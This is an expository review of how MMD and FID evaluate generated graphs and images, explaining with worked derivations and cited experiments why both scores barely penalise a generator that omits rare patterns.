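# Rare patterns in generated graphs and images: what MMD and FID miss, and evaluation by frequency

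## Generators, reference samples and rare patterns

A generative model learns from a collection of examples and produces new examples of the same kind. An image generator learns from pictures and produces new ones, either freely or to match a class label or a line of text. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step. A graph generator produces networks, which consist of nodes and of edges that join pairs of nodes. The standard case is a molecule, with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. Dunn and Koes (2025), in *FlowMol3*, give each atom an element, a charge and a position in space, and each pair of atoms a bond order. Proteins and citation networks can also be represented as graphs. You, Ying and colleagues (2018), in *GraphRNN*, trained an early neural graph generator on both, among other collections. Their model adds one node at a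 time and samples its edges to the existing nodes. Krimmel, Hartout and colleagues (2025), in *PolyGraph Discrepancy*, list the uses of graph generators: working out how to synthesise a given molecule, modelling social networks, and looking for new drugs and materials.

A single output of a generative model can't be marked right or wrong, because many different outputs would do. Millions of molecules, for example, would satisfy a request for a drug-like one. The training data do fix the distribution of outputs, so if six in ten real molecules contain a ring, about six in ten generated ones should too. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) states the aim as a model that "produces data which matches the observed data", and only a whole batch of outputs can have that property. For graphs, You and colleagues write that evaluation "requires a comparison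 between two sets of graphs". The real set is the reference sample.

Researchers have also evaluated generative models by inspecting their outputs and by computing likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to real examples. Inspection helps with pictures, but O'Bray, Horn and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, point out that graphs often can't be compared by eye. Even with pictures, a viewer can spot a deformed hand but can't tell from a hundred good pictures what kind of picture never appears. Likelihood is hard to compute for graphs because a graph with *n* nodes has up to *n*! equivalent descriptions, one for each order in which its nodes can be listed, and a model that builds graphs in sequence would have to sum over all of them. Thompson, Knyazev and colleagues (2022), in *On Evaluation Metrics for Graph Generative Models*, call this intractable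 and add that likelihood may be a poor guide to quality anyway.

Validity checks test single outputs, such as whether every atom in a molecule has a permissible number of bonds. They need no reference sample, which makes them easy to run but also limits them, since a generator that returned only benzene would be 100% valid.

### From two samples to one number

To evaluate a generator, researchers usually collect a generated sample and a reference sample. They turn each graph or image into a descriptor, a list of numbers that stands for it, and compute a distance between the two collections of descriptors. They report that distance as a single number, the aggregate score, and rank generators by it, lowest first.

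The simplest graph descriptor is the degree histogram, which lists the fraction of nodes that have one neighbour, two neighbours, three, and so on. It is quick to compute and does not depend on how the graph is drawn. But it is the same for a ring of six nodes and a ring of seven, since every node in either ring has two neighbours. The other common graph descriptors record how often a node's neighbours are neighbours of each other (the clustering coefficient), how often small arrangements of four nodes occur (orbit counts), or the eigenvalues of a matrix that encodes the edges (the Laplacian spectrum). For images, the usual descriptor comes from Inception, a neural network already trained to classify photographs. One of its late layers turns each image into 2,048 numbers.

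Graph researchers mostly measure the distance with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). MMD uses a kernel, a function that returns higher values for more similar descriptors. Squared MMD is the sum of the average similarities within each sample, minus twice the average similarity between the samples, so it is near zero when the two samples are alike.

The standard score for images is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced. It summarizes each set of images by the mean and covariance of its Inception features, meaning the average of each feature and how the features vary together. The score is the distance between two Gaussian distributions with those means and covariances.

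MMD and FID scores are both hard to interpret on their own. MMD has no natural scale, so the scores alone don't show whether a model at 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ is meaningfully better than one at 4.6 × 10⁻⁷, a question O'Bray and colleagues raise. FID has a rough yardstick, which is the score that real photographs get. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) reports an FID of 1.68 for the validation set of ImageNet, a large labelled photo collection, measured against its training set. Many recent generators report about 1.5 or lower, and the paper's own generator, trained directly on the Fréchet distance, reached 0.72. People can still tell generated images from real ones, so a generator can score better than real photographs on FID without having matched them.

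The choice of reference sample also matters. *GraphRNN* compares generated graphs with held-out test graphs, whereas the ImageNet convention is to take the reference statistics from the training images, so a program that returned the whole training set would get a perfect FID of zero. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) reports that FID tends to behave better when the reference images lie close together in feature space, and that with a more dispersed reference set it can worsen while the images improve. This dependence remains when a different network is used or when MMD replaces the Fréchet distance.

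### Head, torso and tail

A pattern is anything that can be counted in a graph or image, such as a small subgraph, a ring, a class of object or a visual concept. Its support is the share of graphs or images that contain it at least once, so a molecule with three rings counts once towards the support of "ring". *When Graph Language Models Go Beyond Memorization* (Yamada and Sugiyama, 2026) uses this definition for subgraphs.

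In a hypothetical reference sample of 1,000 molecules, 600 contain a ring (any closed loop of atoms), 80 contain a particular side group (a small cluster of atoms attached to the main frame), and 5 contain an unusual ring system (several rings fused in an uncommon way). The supports of these patterns are 60%, 8% and 0.5%.

Ranked by support, the most frequent patterns in a collection form the head, those in between the torso and the rarest the tail. In the invented sample, the ring belongs to the head, the side group to the torso and the unusual ring system to the tail. These terms are relative, and each study sets its own cutoffs. In their experiments, Yamada and Sugiyama count only subgraphs that occur in more than a tenth of the graphs, so even the patterns in their tail are far more common than the unusual ring system, at 0.5%.

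The 5 molecules with the unusual ring system are also among the 600 with a ring. A generator could replace every unusual system with an ordinary ring without changing the count of 600. Much of the difficulty arises because the count of the head pattern can hide the loss of the tail pattern.

Rare patterns matter in drug chemistry. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Molecular Grammars for Generative and Foundation Models in Chemistry*, found only 630 distinct ring systems in DrugBank, a database of drugs, with a small set recurring across many drug-like molecules. Drug chemists increasingly use fused and bridged rings, which the conventional benchmarks under-represent. On two of those benchmarks, modern generators already score close to real data. Huang and colleagues argue that such results leave open how the generators handle more diverse rings. This seems right, because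 a benchmark with few unusual rings can hardly test for them.

### Four ways to fail on a rare pattern

Suppose a generator returns 1,000 molecules, 600 with a ring and 80 with the side group, the same counts as in the reference sample. It can still get the unusual ring system wrong in at least four ways, and a measurement that detects one of these errors can miss the others.

A generator may completely omit a pattern that occurs in 5 of 1,000 molecules. Researchers call the complete loss of one kind of example mode dropping. Thompson and colleagues tested whether the usual scores respond to it. They grouped the graphs of each dataset into clusters, then deleted the clusters one by one from the sample standing in for a generator's output, duplicating the remaining graphs to keep its size constant. In a companion test they replaced graphs with copies of their cluster's central member. A good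 score should rise steadily with the damage, giving a rank correlation of 1 between the two. Over both tests, MMD on degree histograms averaged 0.51 and MMD on clustering coefficients 0.43, although both had reached 0.99 or more when the damage consisted of random graphs or rewired edges. MMD with a different kernel and features from an untrained graph neural network reached 0.95. The weakness therefore lay largely in the usual descriptors and kernels, and less in MMD itself. The deleted clusters were also presumably much larger than a group of 5 molecules out of 1,000.

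Detecting an omission requires listing the reference patterns and checking the generated sample for each one. Yamada and Sugiyama use these checks to compute what they call missing mass, the share of the reference patterns' total frequency that belongs to patterns absent from the sample.

A generator may also produce the ring system too rarely, say in 1 molecule instead of 5, and still pass a presence check. *Discrete Diffusion for Large Graph Generation via Structural Candidate Restriction* (2026) reports such a case. Its model recovered the clustering coefficient better than every other method in the comparison, but on the larger datasets it under-represented the rare nodes with very many neighbours. Detecting this requires comparing each pattern's frequency in the generated and reference samples. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025)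 does so for visual concepts, scoring how far a generator under-produces or over-produces each one relative to natural images. It argues that measures like FID are too coarse to capture such mismatches.

A generator can also produce a rare pattern in malformed form. Suppose it attempts the ring system five times and gets a bond wrong each time. A strict subgraph search would find no matches, so the pattern would be counted as omitted, while a looser search or a person skimming the outputs would count five successes. A validity check may not help either, because a wrongly built ring system can still obey the rules of bonding. Such errors are easier to see in images. *Rare Concept Generation via Counterfactual Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares several generators on prompts for unusual combinations. One method that uses common concepts to generate rare ones produced distorted bicycles.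 Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew an intact rose but left off the smiling face the prompt asked for, which is arguably an omission rather than a malformation. The researchers were promoting a rival method, so their comparison shows that these errors happen but not how often. Rarity is also not the only cause of malformation, since image models have long had trouble with human hands, which are common in photographs. To find malformed patterns, a person or a program that can recognize the correct form has to judge each output.

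Lastly, the generator may produce the ring system only by copying. If it returns five correct molecules and all five are replicas of training examples, every frequency matches, and so does every score built on frequencies. Yamada and Sugiyama found such copying of whole graphs when they trained language models to write graphs as sequences of symbols. On NCI1, a benchmark of chemical compounds, every generated graph was an exact copy of a training graph, and the ranking of subgraphs by support agreed almost perfectly with the training data (a rank correlation of 0.990). They also prove that agreement on any single bounded statistic of this sort cannot distinguish a model that copies from one that has learned the distribution.

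It is less clear whether generators are more likely to copy rare things, partly because papers use "rare" in several senses. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), image classes whose training pictures lie far apart, such as trucks and automobiles, were copied more than airplanes and ships, whose pictures lie closer together. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) planted odd images in a training set of 10,000 small photographs, some once and some up to 32 times. The more atypical the image, the fewer copies the model needed to memorise it, in some cases only one. In contrast, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found that, on data drawn from a tree of rules, models memorised later when whole classes were rare than when fine details were rare. These results can all be true, since a sparse class, an odd image and an infrequent category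 are different things, but they do not support a general rule that generators copy whatever is rare.

Detecting copying requires comparing outputs with the training set, which neither MMD nor FID does as a separate step. *Beyond Flat Walks* (2026) discards generated graphs that are structurally invalid or identical to a training graph, then scores the rest. Inspecting outputs can still miss memorisation. In *From Modes to Memories*, 100,000 generated images contained copies only of pictures that appeared about eight or more times in the training set, but a signal inside the model revealed memorisation of pictures that appeared far fewer times.

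### The question

In Yamada and Sugiyama's small benchmarks, MMD on graph structure, ignoring atom and bond types, stayed below 0.003 on all five datasets. Yet the models never produced patterns that made up 13.5% to 22% of the tail's total frequency. In the head and torso, the missing patterns made up at most 0.8%. Some of that gap is probably chance, since each generated sample held only 1,024 graphs. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, gives the general warning that a small overall discrepancy can coexist with a rare but important error.

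A good aggregate score can give no information about the 0.5% of molecules with the unusual ring system. Five molecules in 1,000 carry very little weight in an average, and the descriptor may give the same numbers for the unusual ring system as for a common one. In some cases the reference sample is also too small. Krimmel and colleagues put the typical graph benchmark at 20 to 40 test graphs, and a pattern with 0.5% support has only about an 18% chance of appearing at least once among 40.

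## How MMD discounts a missing rare pattern

The exact definition of MMD shows how little weight a rare pattern carries.

The kernel k(x, y), which rates the similarity of two graphs, also places each graph at a point in a space with very many dimensions, so that the similarity of two graphs is the inner product of their points. The average position of the graphs in a distribution P is its mean embedding, μ(P). Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, prove that MMD is the distance between the mean embeddings of two distributions. Squaring that distance and multiplying out leaves a formula that needs only similarities:

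MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

The graphs x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average over such draws.

Most graph evaluations use some form of the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two descriptors. The kernel equals 1 for identical descriptors and falls toward 0 as d grows, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With ordinary Euclidean distance, MMD is zero only when the two distributions of descriptors are identical. So with unlimited data, any missing pattern that changes the distribution of descriptors would raise the score, but the increase can be small when the pattern is rare.

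In practice evaluators have n reference graphs x₁, …, xₙ and m generated graphs y₁, …, yₘ, and they replace each average with a sample average:

(1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, yⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(yᵢ, yⱼ)

The first and last sums include each graph's similarity to itself, which is always 1 for a Gaussian kernel. These self-comparisons bias the estimate upward. The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides those sums by n(n−1) and m(m−1).

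### The square of the share

Let ε be the support of a pattern in the real data. The real distribution is then the mixture P = (1−ε)P₀ + εR, where R is the distribution of graphs that contain the pattern and P₀ is the distribution of the rest. Suppose a generator reproduces P₀ perfectly and never produces a graph from R.

Mean embeddings are averages, so they mix in the same proportions: μ(P) = (1−ε)μ(P₀) + εμ(R). Subtracting the generator's embedding gives μ(P) − μ(P₀) = ε(μ(R) − μ(P₀)), and the squared length of that difference is

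MMD²(P, P₀) = ε² · MMD²(R, P₀)

With a kernel between 0 and 1, the factor MMD²(R, P₀) is at most 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, so the penalty for omitting the pattern is at most 2ε². For the unusual ring system in the invented sample, with 0.5% support, this maximum is 0.00005. If a generator produces the ring system in 1 molecule per 1,000 instead of 5, the penalty is proportional to (ε−δ)² instead of ε², where δ is the generated share. That is 64% of the penalty for leaving the ring system out.

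*On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* (2024) contains the unsquared form of this result, for a clean distribution contaminated with a share ε of outliers. Statisticians who worry about outliers want this behaviour. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) studies fitting a model by minimising MMD when a share ε of the data is corrupted, and finds that the error scales with the larger of 1/√n and ε. Corruption below about 1/√n of the data therefore does not slow the fit. But a molecule with an unusual ring system enters the formula exactly as a corrupted record does, so a score that penalises outliers only lightly also penalises a generator only lightly for omitting rare patterns.

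### The noise floor

A perfect generator also gets a positive score from the biased estimate. If both samples hold n graphs from the same distribution, the score averages (2/n)(1 − E[k(x, x′)]). This can reach about 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100, when the kernel gives most pairs a similarity near 0.

| Support of the missing pattern | Largest cost of omitting it, 2ε² | Graphs per sample at which 2/n equals that cost |
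|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02 | 100 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 10,000 |
| 0.5% | 0.00005 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.000002 | 1,000,000 |

No dataset reaches both ceilings in the table, because the penalty for omitting the pattern reaches 2ε² only if the ordinary graphs are all alike, and the floor reaches 2/n only if they are all different. If two random ordinary graphs have a similarity of 0.5, the penalty is at most 1.5ε² and the floor is about 1/n. The penalty for omitting a 1% pattern then matches the floor at roughly 6,700 graphs, which is still far more than most graph benchmarks contain.

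The upward shift distorts comparisons between generators because it is larger when the generated graphs are more varied, and omitting a pattern makes them less varied. The simplest kernel is 1 for two graphs in the same category and 0 otherwise. With this kernel, as Gretton and colleagues show, squared MMD is the sum of squared differences between the category shares. Suppose there are two categories, molecules with the unusual ring system (0.5%) and molecules without it, and the reference sample is large enough to have exactly these shares. A generator that never makes the ring system scores 2 × 0.005² = 0.00005. A perfect generator that returns 40 molecules scores 0.00025 on average, which is five times worse. In about 82% of its samples, no molecule has the ring system, and the two generators tie. In the rest, at least one does, so the ring system's share is 2.5% or more, and this overshoot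 raises the score.

The unbiased estimate puts these averages in the right order, at 0 for the perfect generator and 0.00005 for the other, but it cannot break the ties or remove the scatter. The variance given by Gretton and colleagues implies that, for two samples from the same distribution and a kernel between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the unbiased estimate is at most about 2.8/n. The estimate can also be negative. Gretton and colleagues also show that the smallest distance between mean embeddings that their test can detect shrinks only as one over the square root of the sample size. Since a missing pattern creates a distance proportional to ε, detecting one ten times rarer takes about a hundred times as many graphs.

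Counting takes much less effort if the evaluator already knows which patterns to count. A faithful generator has about a 5% chance of producing 600 graphs without a single instance of a pattern with 0.5% support. Another remedy is to change the weights. Pearson's chi-squared statistic divides each squared difference by the expected share, and Gretton and colleagues cite a result that it is the optimal test of fit for categorical data. In the two-category example, this weighting raises the penalty for omitting the rare pattern from 0.00005 to about 0.005.

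The floor is visible in published scores. *Fast Graph Generation via Autoregressive Noisy Filtration Modeling* (2025) reports an experiment with 8,192 graphs from a single trained model. The researchers scored random subsets of these graphs against 256 test graphs, 64 times for each subset size. With 32 generated graphs, squared MMD averaged 0.042 on clustering coefficients and 0.0047 on the Laplacian spectrum. With 1,024, the averages were 0.017 and 0.0012.

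Sample-size bias may account for much of the result in a comparison by Thompson and colleagues on 100 grid-shaped graphs. They split the real graphs in half and scored one half against the other, which gave 0.042 with their preferred MMD. GRAN, a generator that adds nodes in blocks, looked somewhat worse than real data, at 0.063. But for samples of n and m graphs, the bias can reach 1/n + 1/m. That is 0.04 for two halves of 50, and 0.06 for GRAN's comparison of 100 generated graphs with 20 held-out ones. Both scores are almost equal to these maximum biases, so the gap between them may reflect sample sizes more than GRAN's quality. GraphRNN was clearly worse, at 0.184.

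Krimmel and colleagues repeated this kind of check across generators, descriptors and datasets. At the usual 20 to 40 test graphs, bias dominated the scores, and the unbiased estimate varied too much between subsamples to support a ranking. A common way to avoid choosing a bandwidth is to take the largest MMD over several, but this introduces bias even when each estimate is unbiased. Krimmel and colleagues recommend reporting the variance and using bigger benchmarks, and they released three with 4,096 graphs each. Comparing 2ε² with 2/n puts the smallest noticeable pattern at about 16% support for 40 graphs and about 1.6% for 4,096, so a 0.5% pattern is still well below the threshold.

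### Descriptors shrink the difference again

The ceiling of 2ε² assumes that graphs with the pattern have nothing in common with the others. In practice, MMD²(R, P₀) compares descriptors. Two graphs that differ only in one small part usually have nearly the same descriptor.

An unusual ring system in a 30-atom molecule might differ from an ordinary one by a single extra bond, which gives two atoms three neighbours each instead of two. The degree histogram then loses 2/30 in one bin and gains 2/30 in another, a squared distance of about 0.009. With a bandwidth of 1, the Gaussian kernel gives the two histograms a similarity of 0.9956. If the molecules are otherwise alike, MMD²(R, P₀) is about 0.009, roughly 1/225 of its maximum, and omitting the ring system at 0.5% support raises MMD² by only 0.0000002.

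For small differences like this one, the penalty is roughly 2ε²s²/σ², where s is the share of nodes whose degree changes. It therefore grows with the square of the pattern's size within its graph, as well as the square of its frequency. Doubling the bandwidth cuts the penalty to a quarter. A wide kernel also shrinks the noise, so the ratio of penalty to noise matters more than the penalty itself, but the degree histograms of ordinary molecules often differ by more than one bond's worth. A very narrow kernel does not solve the problem either, because it gives almost every pair of different graphs a similarity near 0. The biased score then approaches 1/n + 1/m for any generator that does not copy the reference graphs.

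The other standard descriptors have blind spots of their own:

- Clustering coefficients respond only to triangles. In a graph without triangles every node scores zero, and most rings in molecules have five or six members.
- Orbit counts stop at four nodes, so they cannot record a whole ring of five or more.
- The Laplacian spectrum depends on the whole graph, and evaluators sort its eigenvalues, which lie between 0 and 2, into a histogram with perhaps 200 bins. A local change may move eigenvalues without moving them to a different bin, and some different graphs share a spectrum entirely.

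None of these descriptors includes the type of a node or an edge, so replacing a carbon atom in a ring with nitrogen leaves all of them unchanged. MMD²(R, P₀) is then exactly zero, and would be even if half the real molecules contained the nitrogen ring. Yamada and Sugiyama count subgraphs with their atom and bond labels attached, so their tail scores can detect losses that structural MMD cannot. Some kernels also use labels. NSPDK, a kernel that compares pairs of small neighbourhoods within two graphs, responded almost perfectly when Thompson and colleagues randomised the atoms and bonds of 1,000 molecules.

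### Choosing a kernel

*GraphRNN* measured the distance between histograms with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to turn one histogram into the other. The 2019 paper on GRAN replaced it with total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between bins, because the earth mover's kernel was slow. O'Bray and colleagues later timed it at 27 minutes for 1,000 graphs, compared with 21 seconds for a Gaussian kernel with Euclidean distance.

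To test whether the choice affected the results, they also ran GraphRNN, GRAN and a third generator, Graph Score Matching, on four collections of synthetic graphs, and scored the outputs with all three kernels, three descriptors and bandwidths from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁵. They identified the generators only as A, B and C. On one collection, switching from the earth mover's kernel to the Euclidean one at the same bandwidth changed which generator scored best on degrees. On another, any of the three could come first, depending on the bandwidth and the number of histogram bins. On clustering coefficients, B clearly scored best at the bandwidths where MMD separated the generators most, but the bandwidth used in published work lay outside that range and put A first.

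Another test damaged real graphs by adding, removing or rewiring more and more edges. With many settings, the MMD score barely changed until the damage was extreme, and with some it fell as the damage increased. Leaving out a pattern with a frequency of 1% is a much smaller change than any of these.

The total variation kernel has a separate defect, which O'Bray and colleagues proved: it is not positive definite, so there is no space in which it is an inner product and MMD is a distance. The ε² rule still holds, because it needs only the expansion of the sums, but MMD²(R, P₀) may be negative, and then omitting a pattern would improve the score. *Gaussian TV MMD Metrics*, a documentation page for polygraph-benchmark, the software library that Krimmel and colleagues maintain, describes the kernel as the most widely used in the literature. The page includes a warning about the defect and also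 suggests Euclidean or linear kernels.

O'Bray and colleagues recommend reporting the MMD between training and test graphs beside each generator's score, to give readers a sense of scale, and choosing the kernel and bandwidth whose score best tracks deliberate damage to real graphs. The first recommendation directly addresses the noise floor. The second helps less with rare patterns, because random edge changes affect nearly every graph, and a bandwidth that suits widespread damage may not suit damage to one graph in a hundred.

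The cluster tests of Thompson and colleagues damaged only part of a distribution. On the features of an untrained network, MMD reached a rank correlation of 0.95 with a Gaussian kernel but only 0.37 with a linear kernel, which compares only the average of each feature. Because the features were the same, the tests separate the effect of the kernel from that of the descriptor. The Gaussian version also used the highest score over ten bandwidths, scaled to the average distance between the graphs. polygraph-benchmark's *RBF MMD Metrics* now offers this combination as a standard option.

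The rank correlation of 0.95 is good evidence that the score rises when whole clusters disappear, but it is not evidence against the discount for rarity, because a rank correlation depends only on order. A score that grows as ε² always rises with the damage, so without noise its rank correlation would be 1, even if the first few deletions barely changed the score. The paper's figures on sample size call for the same caution, because they come from a test in which every generated graph was wrong (ε = 1). In that test, degree MMD needed only 9 graphs and clustering MMD only 7 to tell real graphs from random ones, while the Gaussian MMD on network features needed 42.

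### GRAN and EDGE under a classifier

*Beyond MMD* (Romano, Grassia and Mangioni, 2025) compares MMD with a trained classifier on real networks. Its dataset contains 1,567 networks of five kinds: biological, connectome (maps of neural connections), infrastructure, internet and social. It also includes 300 graphs from each of five textbook random-graph models. The classifier is a graph neural network trained to place graphs of the same class close together, and it assigns each new graph to a class by its nearest neighbours among the training graphs. On held-out graphs, it was nearly perfect for the five random models and more uneven for the real networks.

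Next they trained two generators, GRAN and EDGE, separately on each real class, with graphs of up to 3,000 nodes. EDGE is a diffusion model that starts from an empty graph and adds edges. The table gives the share of graphs that the classifier assigned to the correct class, and the squared MMD on orbit counts and clustering coefficients.

| Class | Real test graphs recognised | GRAN graphs recognised | EDGE graphs recognised | Orbit MMD², GRAN / EDGE | Clustering MMD², GRAN / EDGE |
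|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | 83% | 83% | 80% | 0.046 / 0.041 | 0.082 / 0.406 |
| Connectome | 92% | 0% | 0% | 0.015 / 0.016 | 0.038 / 0.874 |
| Infrastructure | 89% | 3% | 3% | 0.020 / 0.021 | 0.011 / 0.311 |
| Internet | 100% | 0% | 13% | 0.035 / 0.035 | 0.780 / 0.720 |
| Social | 57% | 70% | 20% | 0.042 / 0.042 | 0.067 / 0.105 |

Orbit MMD is lowest for connectomes, yet the classifier classified none of the connectomes generated by GRAN or EDGE correctly and put nearly all of them in the biological class. For social networks, the two generators had almost the same MMD on degrees, orbits and the spectrum, but the classifier classified 70% of GRAN's graphs correctly and 20% of EDGE's.

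Romano and colleagues' results support a narrower claim than their conclusion that MMD fails to assess the quality of generated graphs. MMD detected several of the failures, with clustering scores above 0.7 for both generators on internet graphs and spectral scores of 0.75 for GRAN and 1.15 for EDGE on connectomes. The clearest miss is GRAN on infrastructure, where four of the five descriptors scored below 0.03 and the classifier recognised 3% of the generated graphs. Even there the degree score was 0.11, and it is hard to know what counts as low without a score comparing real graphs with held-out real graphs.

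The classifier must put every graph in one of ten classes, so even a generated graph unlike any of them gets a label, and odd graphs may simply be labelled "biological". It recognised GRAN's generated social networks more often than real ones, which suggests that a high recognition rate for social networks is weak evidence of quality. Krimmel and colleagues avoid the forced choice among ten classes by training a classifier only to tell generated graphs from real ones.

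These failures were also common. Each generator learned a single class, and in most classes the classifier rejected nearly everything the generator made, so ε was close to 1 and squaring it made little difference. Where individual MMD scores stayed low, the descriptors probably failed to capture the difference between generated and real data. They can miss a rare pattern in the same way, and ε² then shrinks whatever difference they do capture.

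## How FID discounts a missing rare cluster

FID reduces each set of images to the mean and covariance of its Inception features. A rare cluster barely changes either, so as the cluster gets rarer, the penalty for leaving it out shrinks nearly as fast as the ε² penalty under MMD.

The formula is

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

The subscript r stands for real images and g for generated ones. μ is the mean of the 2,048 features, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which has about four million entries. The first term is the squared distance between the two means. It rises when the generated images have, on average, too much or too little of some feature. The second term compares the covariances, so it rises when the generated images are too alike or too varied. Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula becomes (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ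 − σ_g)², where σ is the standard deviation.

*A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (Wu, 2026) traces the idea behind FID to a 1957 paper by Maurice Fréchet, which measured the distance between two probability distributions by pairing their values as closely as possible. The Wasserstein-2 distance uses the pairing with the smallest average squared distance. It is hard to compute in general but has an exact formula for two Gaussians. FID uses that formula, so it is an exact distance between two Gaussian approximations of the data.

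The Gaussians that FID fits to Inception features match them poorly. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana et al., 2024) reports three standard normality tests on the features of 30,000 photographs, all of which rejected normality with p-values of practically zero. Jayasumana and colleagues had expected this because Inception was trained to sort images into 1,000 classes, so its features should form many clusters.

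### A cluster five units away

Suppose the real images form two Gaussian groups, and within each group every feature varies independently with a variance of 1. A share ε of the images belongs to a cluster centered 5 units away from the rest along one direction. A generator reproduces the rest perfectly but never produces an image from the cluster.

The cluster is easy to recognise, since a dividing line halfway between the two groups would misplace fewer than 1% of the images in either. But the cluster shifts the real mean towards it by only 5ε, so the mean term is 25ε². It also raises the real variance along that direction from 1 to 1 + 25ε(1−ε), so the covariance term is (√(1 + 25ε(1−ε)) − 1)². All other directions match and add nothing.

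| Share of the data in the cluster | Mean term | Covariance term | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 0.0025 | 0.0137 | 0.016 |
| 0.5% | 0.0006 | 0.0036 | 0.0043 |
| 0.1% | 0.000025 | 0.00015 | 0.00018 |

The total FID falls about 55-fold as the missing cluster's share drops from 10% to 1%, and about 90-fold as it drops from 1% to 0.1%. A purely quadratic score would fall 100-fold each time. For a small share ε, the total is close to 181ε², and most of it comes from the covariance term.

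If the cluster lies D units away, the small-share formula is ε²(D² + D⁴/4). Moving the cluster from 5 units to 10 raises the penalty about 14-fold, and moving it to 2.5 cuts it about 11-fold, so a rare pattern that changes a picture only slightly adds even less to FID. FID can still respond to a few extremely unusual images, because once εD² is well above 1, the square root flattens the covariance term and the penalty becomes roughly proportional to ε. A cluster with 0.5% of the data would add about 1.8 if it lay 30 units away.

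Much of the discount arises because FID compares Gaussian approximations instead of the actual distributions. In the five-unit example, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between the actual distributions is about 0.064 when the cluster holds 1% of the data and 0.0036 when it holds 0.1%. This distance falls 18-fold, while FID falls 90-fold.

Real Inception features are correlated and have unequal variances, so 0.016 is not comparable to a published FID. The ratio between the penalties for different shares still applies to real features, as long as the shares are small and the cluster stays the same.

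### Reweighting and deleting ImageNet classes

An experiment on real photographs shows the same near-quadratic pattern. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) scored sets of 50,000 real ImageNet images in place of a generator's output. With all 1,000 classes equally common, the FID was 0.76, the floor for a sample of that size. They then split the classes into groups of 100 and 900 and raised the smaller group's share in steps from its natural 10%.

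| Share of images from the 100 classes | FID | Excess over 0.76 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.32 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 2.73 | 1.97 |
| 40% | 4.89 | 4.13 |
| 50% | 7.72 | 6.96 |

The excess grows 3.5-fold when the shift doubles from 10 to 20 percentage points, and 3.5-fold again when it doubles to 40. Extrapolating this trend to a shift of one percentage point gives an excess of about 0.006.

Vashist and colleagues also deleted classes outright. FID rose to 7.80 with 500 classes missing and 35.46 with 900 missing. They tried no smaller deletion, but the effect of losing one class can be roughly estimated. If classes differ from one another in unrelated directions, the usual formula for sampling without replacement implies that losing one random class raises FID by about a thousandth as much as losing 500, or 0.007. Larger deletions raised FID somewhat less than the formula predicts from the 500-class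 result, so 0.01 may be a safer estimate. A generator that never draws one of ImageNet's thousand classes would therefore probably have an FID only about 0.01 higher.

A similar effect appears in time series. *Quantifying Quality of Class-Conditional Generative Models in Time-Series Domain* (2022) applied a Fréchet distance to time-series features and deleted classes one at a time. The score changed little over the first few deletions and then rose sharply.

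### Equal means and covariances

A generator that omits the rare cluster can get a better FID by distorting the ordinary images than by reproducing them perfectly. In the toy example with a 1% cluster, it could move all its images 0.05 units towards the missing cluster and spread them 12% more widely along that direction. Its mean and covariance would then equal those of the real data, so its FID would be zero.

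Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, proves that every distribution whose features vary at all shares its mean and covariance with some other distribution. For example, Vashist and colleagues point out that a Gaussian and a uniform distribution over a cube can share both, although the uniform distribution has no tails. Berthet, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, show how to match the mean and covariance of any target distribution by placing two suitably weighted points on each axis of its covariance, one on either side of the mean. In Inception's feature space, this takes at most 4,096 distinct points, even for a whole photo collection.

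Chen applied the idea to actual pixels, starting from random noise and adjusting 512 small images until their Inception mean and covariance approached those of an ImageNet reference sample. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while 512 held-out real photographs scored 58.6 against the same reference. The real score is so high because 512 images are far too few to estimate four million covariances. Repeating the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gave 31.1 for the noise and 76.0 for real images.

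A bigger sample does not remove the problem. Chen also built a two-humped distribution of features with the same underlying mean and covariance as real ones. Its FID was 24.5 with 2,000 images per sample, against 24.3 for real features, and 2.00 with 25,000, against 1.99.

KID, an MMD on the same Inception features, is only partly better than FID. Its kernel is a cubic polynomial, so KID compares averages of products of up to three features and is zero when those averages match. It also gave Chen's noise images a slightly smaller distance to the reference than the held-out photographs.

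Chen tuned the images against the same sample used to score them, so no ordinary generator would produce this noise by accident. The practical question is how far normal training pushes generators in the same direction. Yang and colleagues trained generators directly on the Fréchet distance and found that using features from newer networks often gave better-looking images but worse FID scores. *AdvFD* (2026) uses the term "Fréchet hacking" for the opposite outcome, in which FID improves while the images look worse. In its test, a single learned disturbance lowered a generator's FID from 3.31 to 2.56 while adding visible artifacts.

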